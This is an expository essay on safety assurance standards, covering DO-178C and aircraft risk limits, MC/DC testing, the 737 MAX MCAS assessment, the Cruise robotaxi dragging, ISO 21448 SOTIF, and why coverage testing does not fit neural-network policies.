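Regulators and aircraft manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable through certification rules and a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Software developers who follow DO-178C later receive the result as a letter from A to E, the design assurance level (DAL), which DO-178C calls the software level. The level determines how much evidence they must produce that the software meets its requirements. DO-178C does not define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and developers never have to decide how much risk is acceptable to follow it.

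The American standards organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as one way to comply with its rules. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

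### Where regulators set the acceptable risk

The central American rule for airliners is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to comply. Engineers list the failure conditions, meaning the effects that failures or errors could have on the aircraft or people, such as the loss of every airspeed display during an approach. They classify each condition by its effect, and each class sets a limit on a condition's average probability per flight hour.

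| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
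| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive that failure.

Engineers usually meet the limit by combining parts that fail independently. Suppose a main unit fails once in a million hours, and a hidden fault disables its backup for a thousandth of the time. Both are then out of action together about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹), which just meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. As with ASIL decomposition, this works only if the units are independent, so engineers also look for shared causes of failure, such as a fire.

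The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the British certification of Concorde and the rules that followed it. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all system faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

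10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figures were therefore based on the accident record of the day, as was HSE's limit for workers. The number of conditions, one hundred, was assumed for convenience. If an aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the British authority intended. The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed with them have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat them as accident-rate goals. Showing by calculation that a condition meets the 10⁻⁹ limit is also not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. This caution is sensible because no flight-test programme could observe such a low rate directly.

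### From a failure condition to a software level

Two companion documents connect the aircraft's safety assessment to DO-178C. ARP4761A covers the assessment, and ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the process. Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, assign them to systems, and work out what would happen if each function failed. Severity and probability together define the acceptable risk. The engineers then pass requirements and levels down to individual hardware and software items.

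The same function can need different levels depending on where it is used. Luettig and colleagues studied an experimental system that identifies which lamp is connected to an aircraft's electronics. Leaving the cabin lamps dark has no safety effect, because the emergency lighting is bright enough, but leaving the emergency lighting dark is a hazardous failure condition. After also considering other failures, including a possible fire, they assigned the system level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

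The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. An objective is something the developers must show, for example that tests cover every high-level requirement. The table uses counts from Rapita Systems, a supplier of software verification tools. Other published counts of the objectives that need independence are slightly lower.

| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code coverage required |
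|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means the person who verifies an item did not produce it, according to Ansys, another supplier of engineering software. A programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking the code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives require a second person.

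The largest step is from level D to level C. Level D has no objectives for detailed requirements or source code (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*). Developers at that level mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. From level C upwards, they also have to account for how the program works inside.

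### Why software has no failure probability

Rapita Systems also prints a failure rate beside each level, with 10⁻⁹ next to level A. This rate applies to the failure condition, to which hardware, software and people may all contribute. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the software, so the figure does not mean that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended, such as a pump seizing. An error is a mistake by the crew or maintenance staff, or in the requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. Because a program's faults are errors, engineers can enter a failure rate for the pump in their calculations but have only a software level for the program that controls it.

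DO-178C, like ISO 26262, treats software faults as systematic, not random. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods that work well for the quality of physical devices do not apply to software. Engineers once relied on exhaustive testing to find design errors, but it works only for simple systems.

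The alternative is development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. This is a reasonable response to something nobody can measure, but it leaves a gap. The safety assessment may require a catastrophic condition to be as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour, but nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives makes software errors that rare. ISO 26262 has the same gap between its grades and the risk they are supposed to control.

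### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Most of the work DO-178C requires is comparing one document with another. Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 verification objectives, well over half of the standard's total. Developers must also maintain two-way links among the requirements at every level, the source code and the tests.

Suppose an airliner has ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift after landing. Raising them in flight could be disastrous, so a system requirement allows them to rise only on the ground. A high-level software requirement defines "on the ground" to mean either that the switches on the left and right landing gear are both compressed or that the aircraft is moving at less than 40 knots. (This simplifies an exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues.) Low-level requirements name the signals and say how often to read them, and a programmer turns these into a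 line of code. A tester writes tests from the requirements without relying on the code.

A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code and tests to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and follow them back from the code to find lines that no requirement calls for. If the programmer has added a maintenance shortcut that raises the spoilers on command, no requirement will call for it, and someone will have to justify or remove it.

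The programmer can legitimately add some behavior that no higher requirement specifies. For example, the software might ignore any change in a switch that lasts less than a tenth of a second, because the switches bounce on landing. This addition becomes a derived requirement. DO-178C requires developers to report derived requirements to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who may know that a tenth of a second matters. Risk therefore enters the software process a second time, when the developers' choices go back for assessment.

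### Testing each condition in a decision

The most demanding coverage objective, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only at level A. A condition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the left switch is compressed". A decision is the complete logical expression built from such conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues, writing for the previous version of the standard, give four requirements for MC/DC:

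- The tests use every point of entry to and exit from the program.
- Every condition is true in at least one test and false in at least one other.
- Every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once.
- Each condition, by itself, is shown to change the outcome of its decision.

The usual way to meet the last requirement is to change one condition while holding the others fixed. The rule for deciding whether the aircraft is on the ground has the form "(A and B) or C", where A is the left switch, B is the right switch and C is a speed below 40 knots. Four tests are enough to meet the requirement for this rule.

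| Test | A | B | C | Outcome | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | On the ground | Both switches together are sufficient |
| 2 | False | True | False | In the air | Compared with test 1, A changes the outcome |
| 3 | True | False | False | In the air | Compared with test 1, B changes the outcome |
| 4 | False | True | True | On the ground | Compared with test 2, C changes the outcome |

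Test 1 represents an aircraft rolling fast after touchdown. In tests 2 and 3, only one side of the landing gear has touched the runway. Test 4 might represent an aircraft taxiing with a faulty left switch. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between A and B, test 2 would wrongly give "on the ground", and the spoilers could rise with one set of wheels still in the air.

Weaker forms of coverage can miss this mistake. Statement coverage requires only that each line runs at least once, so test 1 alone is enough. Decision coverage requires one true and one false outcome. Test 1 and a test with all three conditions false would satisfy it, and both would pass even with the wrong "or" in place.

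Testing all eight combinations of A, B and C would be easy, but some decisions have many more conditions. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne units. Four in five expressions had only one condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

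Running only these four tests can miss an error. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote an "exclusive or" before C, which makes the expression true if the switches are both compressed or the speed is low, but false if all three conditions are true. All four tests would still pass and achieve full MC/DC, yet the software would treat a parked aircraft, with both switches compressed and no speed, as airborne. The test that exposes the error has all three conditions true, and Hayhurst and colleagues note in an equivalent example that this test adds nothing to MC/DC. A tester working from the requirement would surely have tried a parked aircraft, though, which is one reason DO-178C starts with the requirements.

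### What coverage is for

Coverage measures how thorough a set of tests is. Developers check that their tests cover every requirement, then run them and record which parts of the code they exercised. An unexercised part may mean that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. The spoiler shortcut would also show up as unexercised code, because no test based on a requirement would trigger it.

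When tests leave some code unexercised, developers have to find out why, then correct the requirements, add a test based on them, or remove the code. They cannot write the test from the code itself, because such a test would tend to confirm whatever the code already does and could never reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a wrong number in the code. If the programmer had typed 140 knots instead of 40, tests at 20 and 200 knots would still make the speed condition true once and false once, and both would pass. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend testing just below, at and just above such a limit. If the engineers who wrote the requirement had chosen the wrong speed, the software would still pass these tests, because they check only that the code matches the requirement.

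### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when software follows a specification based on a mistaken safety assessment. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, described the design and how Boeing assessed it in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), written while two crashes were still under investigation.

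MCAS worked when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. It pushed the nose down if the angle-of-attack reading from either of two sensors was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. All 157 people aboard died.

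A malfunction had clearly made the sensor readings wrong, but the software responded to them as Boeing had designed it to. A tester checking it against its specification would have found that it correctly moved the tail when the reported angle crossed the threshold.

The mistake was in the safety assessment. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classed this as "major" in normal flight. It based that rating on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail.

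Boeing tested the rating with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects. In both crashes, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response.

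Rating a failure condition too low relaxes its probability limit. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the limit for major conditions allows ten occurrences a year, while the limit for catastrophic ones allows one in a thousand years. A catastrophic rating would also have meant that no single failure could be allowed to cause the condition, and a design in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS would have been hard to defend. More rigorous software development would not have corrected the rating. Under DO-178C, a major condition normally leads to level C, and moving to level A adds nine objectives, none of which tests whether pilots react as the safety assessment assumes.

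Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them across all its models. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same sensor fault, switched off the electric trim and continued safely. This suggests that crews could respond as expected, but a safety assessment depends on their doing so reliably. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the crews in the two accidents had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed.

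After the crashes, Congress passed a law that led the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilot response times. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. But the guidance describes estimating the probability of crew errors as infeasible. Once a manufacturer has shown that the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, it may assume in its calculations that the crew's corrective action always succeeds.

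### How the two standards compare

| | ISO 26262 | DO-178C with the aircraft safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk target | No explicit target for the vehicle; the grade stands in for one | Regulator's probability limit for each class of failure condition |
| What sets the rigour | Severity, exposure and controllability | Severity of the effect |
| Human operator | Rating for how well an average driver could avoid harm | Assumed response of a trained crew, included when judging the effect |
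| Hardware | 10⁻⁸ per hour for each ASIL D safety goal | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition, with no single failure allowed to cause it |
| Software | Methods that become stricter with the grade, and no failure rate | Objectives that increase with the level, and no failure rate |
| Requirements | Must be complete for the argument to work | Must be complete for the argument to work |

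The source of the risk target is clearer in aviation than in ISO 26262, because aviation's limits were derived from a total for the whole aircraft and ISO 26262 never states a total. The difference is smaller in practice, because the figure of 100 failure conditions was only an assumption and aircraft engineers do not normally add up the probabilities of the individual conditions to check them against the total.

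The standards also treat rare situations differently. ISO 26262 uses an exposure rating, whereas aircraft engineers must usually assume that the aircraft will encounter any condition it is designed for, such as flying in cloud. The FAA lists some probabilities that they may use. Aircraft engineers therefore have less room to lower a rating by dividing situations into ever rarer ones.

Both standards rely on people to notice and correct faults. Without a pilot or driver, engineers can no longer assume that someone will do this, so more conditions are likely to count as hazardous or catastrophic. ISO 26262 makes the assumption visible as a separate rating that a reviewer can challenge, whereas in aviation it can be left implicit in a classification such as "major".

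Neither method works if the requirements are incomplete. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, observes that DO-178C and its companion documents assume that engineers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests. Regulators are therefore developing additional guidance for machine learning. The assumption is more plausible for conventional aircraft systems, partly because certification standards and precedent limit the weather and other outside conditions that engineers must consider. There is no comparable limit on what might enter a road or a care-home corridor. Even in aviation, Boeing's engineers missed the effect of several alarms at once, although they had a specified function and an established crew procedure to check.

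## What if a machine does harm without any malfunction?

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed.

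Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautioned that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that the published version is heavily redacted. The unredacted text still describes in detail what the software did before and after the crash.

### What the software detected

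The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table follows the timeline that Koopman (2024) pieced together in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from Exponent's analysis and a law firm's report in the same filing.

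| Seconds from contact | Event | Software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman and the Nissan are on converging paths | Predicts both paths but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's path |
| −2.0 | She is tumbling over the Nissan | Begins to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
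| −0.25 | The car is travelling at 19.1 mph | Detects something in the lane, brakes and steers |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Rejects the spot as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Her body is holding the car back | Detects a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop |
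| 8.8 | The car stops for good | Has not recognised a person under the car |

The dragging followed from the entry at zero seconds. After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending partly on the point of impact, which it worked out from the positions of nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

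Pulling over was a safety feature, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop out of the way of traffic. Koopman notes that the car might have kept going for up to 100 feet if the slipping wheels had not triggered a different stop.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because she landed 0.78 seconds before contact and drivers typically need more than a second just to react. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking the moment she landed. Koopman adds that the car had earlier warning, because its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. As for the dragging, Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

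### Whether "malfunction" describes it

In one sense the car did malfunction. ISO 26262 counts any departure from design intent as a malfunction, and Cruise did not intend its cars to drag people. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise called the problem a defect and explained that the car could pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response". But if design intent includes everything the designers would have wanted, every accident is a malfunction and the word no longer helps engineers look for problems. The methods of ISO 26262 find departures from a written specification.

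In the narrower sense, the software did what its developers had built it to do, given a wrong estimate of where the woman was. The recall covered 950 units and listed all of them as having the defect, so comparing this car with the others would have revealed nothing unusual. The map label comes closest to an ordinary fault, but Koopman responds that mapping errors are inevitable and that a car has to be able to cope with them.

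ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), acknowledges that problems that cause harm without a malfunction could be treated as systematic faults, but says they need different countermeasures. This approach is sensible because how the problems are classified matters less than whether someone is responsible for looking for them before they hurt anyone, and ISO 26262 does not assign that responsibility.

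### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies", and takes its definition of unreasonable risk unchanged from ISO 26262. The new standard covers functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. It excludes airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have methods they trust.

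A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can cause harm even when nothing has failed. ISO's example of an insufficient specification is one that omits an unusual road sign, so the car cannot process it. The care-home robot has the same problem when it meets a leaning resident. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the computer's speed.

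The Cruise car seems to have had both problems. Its lidar could not properly detect someone lying against the bumper, which is a performance limit. Its planning software checked whether other road users' paths would cross the car's path but not whether two of those road users might collide with each other, which looks like a gap in the specification. Koopman found another possible gap. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

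With learned components, it can be hard to tell a gap in the specification from a limit of the model. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that such a component learns what a pedestrian is from training data, without a formal specification. The data therefore serve as the specification. If the component misses people in wheelchairs, the cause could be a gap in the data or a limit of the model.

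An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. In the Cruise recall, the triggering condition was a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The braking is the hazardous behaviour, and it hurts people only if the scenario also contains something like a lorry close behind.

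Foreseeable misuse can also contribute to harm. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town may cause the car to miss a stop sign, and ISO treats this direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car can no longer correct its mistakes, though the driver does not cause them. ISO calls this indirect misuse, and expects engineers to consider both kinds. Deliberate tampering is outside the standard.

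### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. The table gives examples for a car that relies on a camera to detect pedestrians.

| Area | Scenario | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses under an overcast sky | Confirm and enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun | Reduce the risk by changing the design |
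| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A glass tower reflects the midday sun into the camera | Discover, then treat as known |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses carrying a kite | Discover if possible |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) defines it in terms of probability, which is better because a team could remove a thousand hazardous scenarios from its list and barely reduce the risk if cars almost never meet them.

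The work is a loop, which in outline goes like this:

1. Engineers specify the function and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which it should work.
2. They identify hazardous behaviour, rate how severe and how controllable the results would be, and set acceptance criteria.
3. They look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce this behaviour.
4. If the car's response is not acceptable, they improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to a driver or guard against misuse. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis.
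5. They test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones.
6. They decide whether to recommend release, and keep watching the cars in operation.

An acceptance criterion is the condition that residual risk must meet for the system to be released, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is a value that engineers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a test run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that ISO permits qualitative criteria but heavily promotes quantitative ones. Examples of criteria include positive risk balance and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). ISO leaves the choice among them, which is a moral judgement, to the manufacturer.

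### A pedestrian in low sun

Suppose a driverless car is heading west shortly before sunset and a man in a dark coat steps off the kerb. The glare overwhelms the camera, the software detects no pedestrian, and the car continues at 30 mph. The insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to handle very bright and very dark areas in one image. The specification may also have a gap if the ODD mentions "daylight" but not the height of the sun. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object and whatever makes it hard to detect, which here means the man and his coat as well as the sun.

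The engineers set an acceptance criterion of one collision of this sort per 100 million kilometres, or 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. They then estimate the current rate. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The car drives into a low sun for 2% of its distance, has to brake for a crossing pedestrian once every 500 kilometres, misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in such glare, and hits half of those it misses:

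0.02 × 0.002 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per kilometre.

This rate is twice the limit, and the true rate may be higher. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* cites ISO's warning that triggering conditions are generally not independent of scenarios. For example, the winter sun is low when children walk to school. If pedestrians cross five times as often at those hours, the rate rises to 10⁻⁷, ten times the limit.

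The engineers add a thermal camera, which detects body heat and is unaffected by glare. If it catches 19 of every 20 pedestrians that the first camera misses, the rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the limit. Until they fit it, they can restrict the function by making the car drive more slowly into a low sun or keeping it off the road at those hours. They also add the sun's height to the ODD.

The team now needs evidence that the new system works. To meet the criterion, it must miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 in glare, so a suitable validation target would be 30,000 representative crossings without a miss. The team would stage some of these crossings with dummies on a test track, with the sun at different heights, and simulate most of the rest from recorded glare. Passing would show only that the car can handle the scenario the team thought of.

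The thermal camera also has insufficiencies. On a hot evening, when the sun is low, a person may be at nearly the same temperature as the road surface. Both cameras could then miss the same man, so the figure of 19 in 20 would no longer hold. The team has to analyse and test that combination as well.

Finally, the team drives the car on ordinary roads to look for scenarios missing from its list. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios must also meet the acceptance criteria. One day, the car nearly hits a cyclist beside a glass tower that is reflecting the sun. This scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the engineers repeat the process. It is much harder to estimate how many more such scenarios remain.

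### Hazards in parts without a safety grade

Under ISO 26262, a part whose failure would not matter much can be graded QM, which calls for no special safety measures. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that such a part can still cause serious harm through a functional insufficiency. They are responding to some engineers' belief that QM parts need no analysis of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

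The case study is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while remaining responsible for the car. Learned perception software checks that the car is on a suitable road. In the dangerous scenario, the car is on an unsuitable road close to a motorway, and the software wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

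Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448 they kept the same severity and controllability ratings. That standard calls for an assessment of residual risk whenever both are above zero, however rare the situation, so the event needs an acceptance criterion even though it needs no ASIL.

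They then used a tree of possible causes to show how a hidden flaw in what the software had learned could lead to the collision, and derived requirements from it. The software must combine satellite positioning, cameras and radar. If its confidence that the car is on a permitted road falls below 0.80, it must ask the driver to take over and begin slowing the car within a tenth of a second. If tests show the risk is still too high, engineers can raise that threshold to 0.85.

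The argument about QM is right and follows directly from how the two standards work. The numbers are less convincing. One requirement allows one false classification of the road every ten hours, or every 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The example acceptance criterion is one undesired event per million kilometres. These figures are compatible only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event, and Abbaspour and colleagues give no evidence for that. They also assume that the initial risk exceeds the criterion, without measuring that risk. The case study shows that a QM grade cannot rule out this kind of hazard, but it does not show how often the hazard occurs.

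### Acceptable at first release?

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 deals with gaps in requirements, but object that it is based on the assumption that a manufacturer can find and fix enough of them to achieve absence of unreasonable risk before the first release. Doing so may be impossible if the hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare hazards.

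Suppose that 100,000 different hazards each occur once in ten billion kilometres. Together they occur once every 100,000 kilometres. A developer that tests a car for ten million kilometres will encounter about 100 of them, nearly all different. If its engineers fix every one, as the loop requires, the total rate will fall by only 0.1%.

ISO 21448 also applies after release. Its stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase that covers what to monitor in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard allows for this kind of improvement, but they prefer UL 4600 because it treats the absence of unreasonable risk at first release as an expectation that may be quite uncertain. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to track safety indicators and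 use what they learn to revise the design.

The reply answers only part of the objection. Monitoring can correct a mistaken judgement about risk, but somebody still has to make that judgement before release, and people on the road bear the risk until the correction comes. Cruise investigated and wrote new software that would have kept the car stationary. But its review of past driving data and simulations took about three weeks, and cars with the same software kept operating without drivers until Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permit.

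Developers can also prepare for scenarios they have not foreseen. Preventing the dragging did not require foreseeing the sequence of events in the crash. Cruise employees called the expectation that the car should have tracked the woman through the crash an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests the simpler precaution of waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. A car that waits in a traffic lane creates some risk of its own, but such a rule would cover many crashes that no one has foreseen.

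## Why do software assurance methods not fit a learned policy, and what has been proposed instead?

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 or DO-178C write down what a program should do, find the code that does it and test that code. This approach does not fit a learned policy well because it examines the policy's program, while almost everything that can go wrong is in the weights, a long list of numbers that the program uses. The program is short, and it multiplies, adds and compares in the same way whatever the task. The weights determine whether the policy hands over a cup or steers a car. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the policy's outputs come close enough to the recorded examples.

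### Requirements and traceability

The developers of the care-home robot can write some requirements for its arm, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance between a hot cup and anyone's face, but not a complete rule for turning camera images into movements. Even for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. Conventional programs can also have too many inputs to list, but engineers can group them with a rule such as "below 40 knots". Nobody has a comparable rule for which patterns of pixels show a resident leaning forward, so the developers used recordings instead.

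In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the regulator EASA (2026) noted that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, as they do for conventional systems.

Without detailed requirements, reviewers have nothing to trace a network's weights to. One weight can affect the output for many unrelated images, and Dmitriev and colleagues regard tracing weights to particular functions as practically impossible. A reviewer cannot find separate lines of code for an unwanted response, as they could for the maintenance shortcut in the ground-spoiler program, because the same weights also produce the responses the developers want.

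Dmitriev and colleagues also considered treating the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C lets developers keep in a separate file. This does not solve the problem, because the developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file.

### Full coverage from two tests

Suppose a very small network sets the speed of the robot's arm from a single input, d, the distance in metres to the nearest person. The arm should stay still if anyone is within 1 metre, speed up steadily between 1 and 2 metres, and move at 1 metre per second beyond that. The network has two neurons, which are small calculations whose results feed into the output. Each neuron gives zero if its calculation comes out negative:

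h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 2)

The speed is a weighted sum of the two:

v = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂.

Two training runs end with different weights. Run A gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and run B gives w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −9. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Distance (m) | h₁ | h₂ | Speed after run A (m/s) | Speed after run B (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
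| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The developers first test the network at 3 metres, which runs every line of code and activates both neurons. They then test it at 0.5 metres, which leaves both neurons at zero. A and B give the right answers in both tests. But with someone 1.5 metres away, B moves the arm five times as fast as it should, and at 4 metres it moves the arm backwards.

A coverage tool would report 100% for both versions because they run exactly the same code. Coverage is meant to reveal code that the tests missed, and these tests missed none. Large networks have the same problem. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

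Developers could require more, such as a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons. The small network has only three possible combinations, and a test at 1.5 metres would cover the missing one and expose B. But each extra neuron can double the number of combinations. A network of 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, and many networks are far larger. Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for networks, but Dmitriev and colleagues observed in 2022 that many of the new methods were still at an early stage.

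A tester who had read the requirement would have tried 1.5 metres anyway, because distance is a single quantity with an obvious middle. The tester would have no obvious midpoint to try between an image of a resident sitting upright and an image of one reaching for a glove.

### Deterministic but hard to predict

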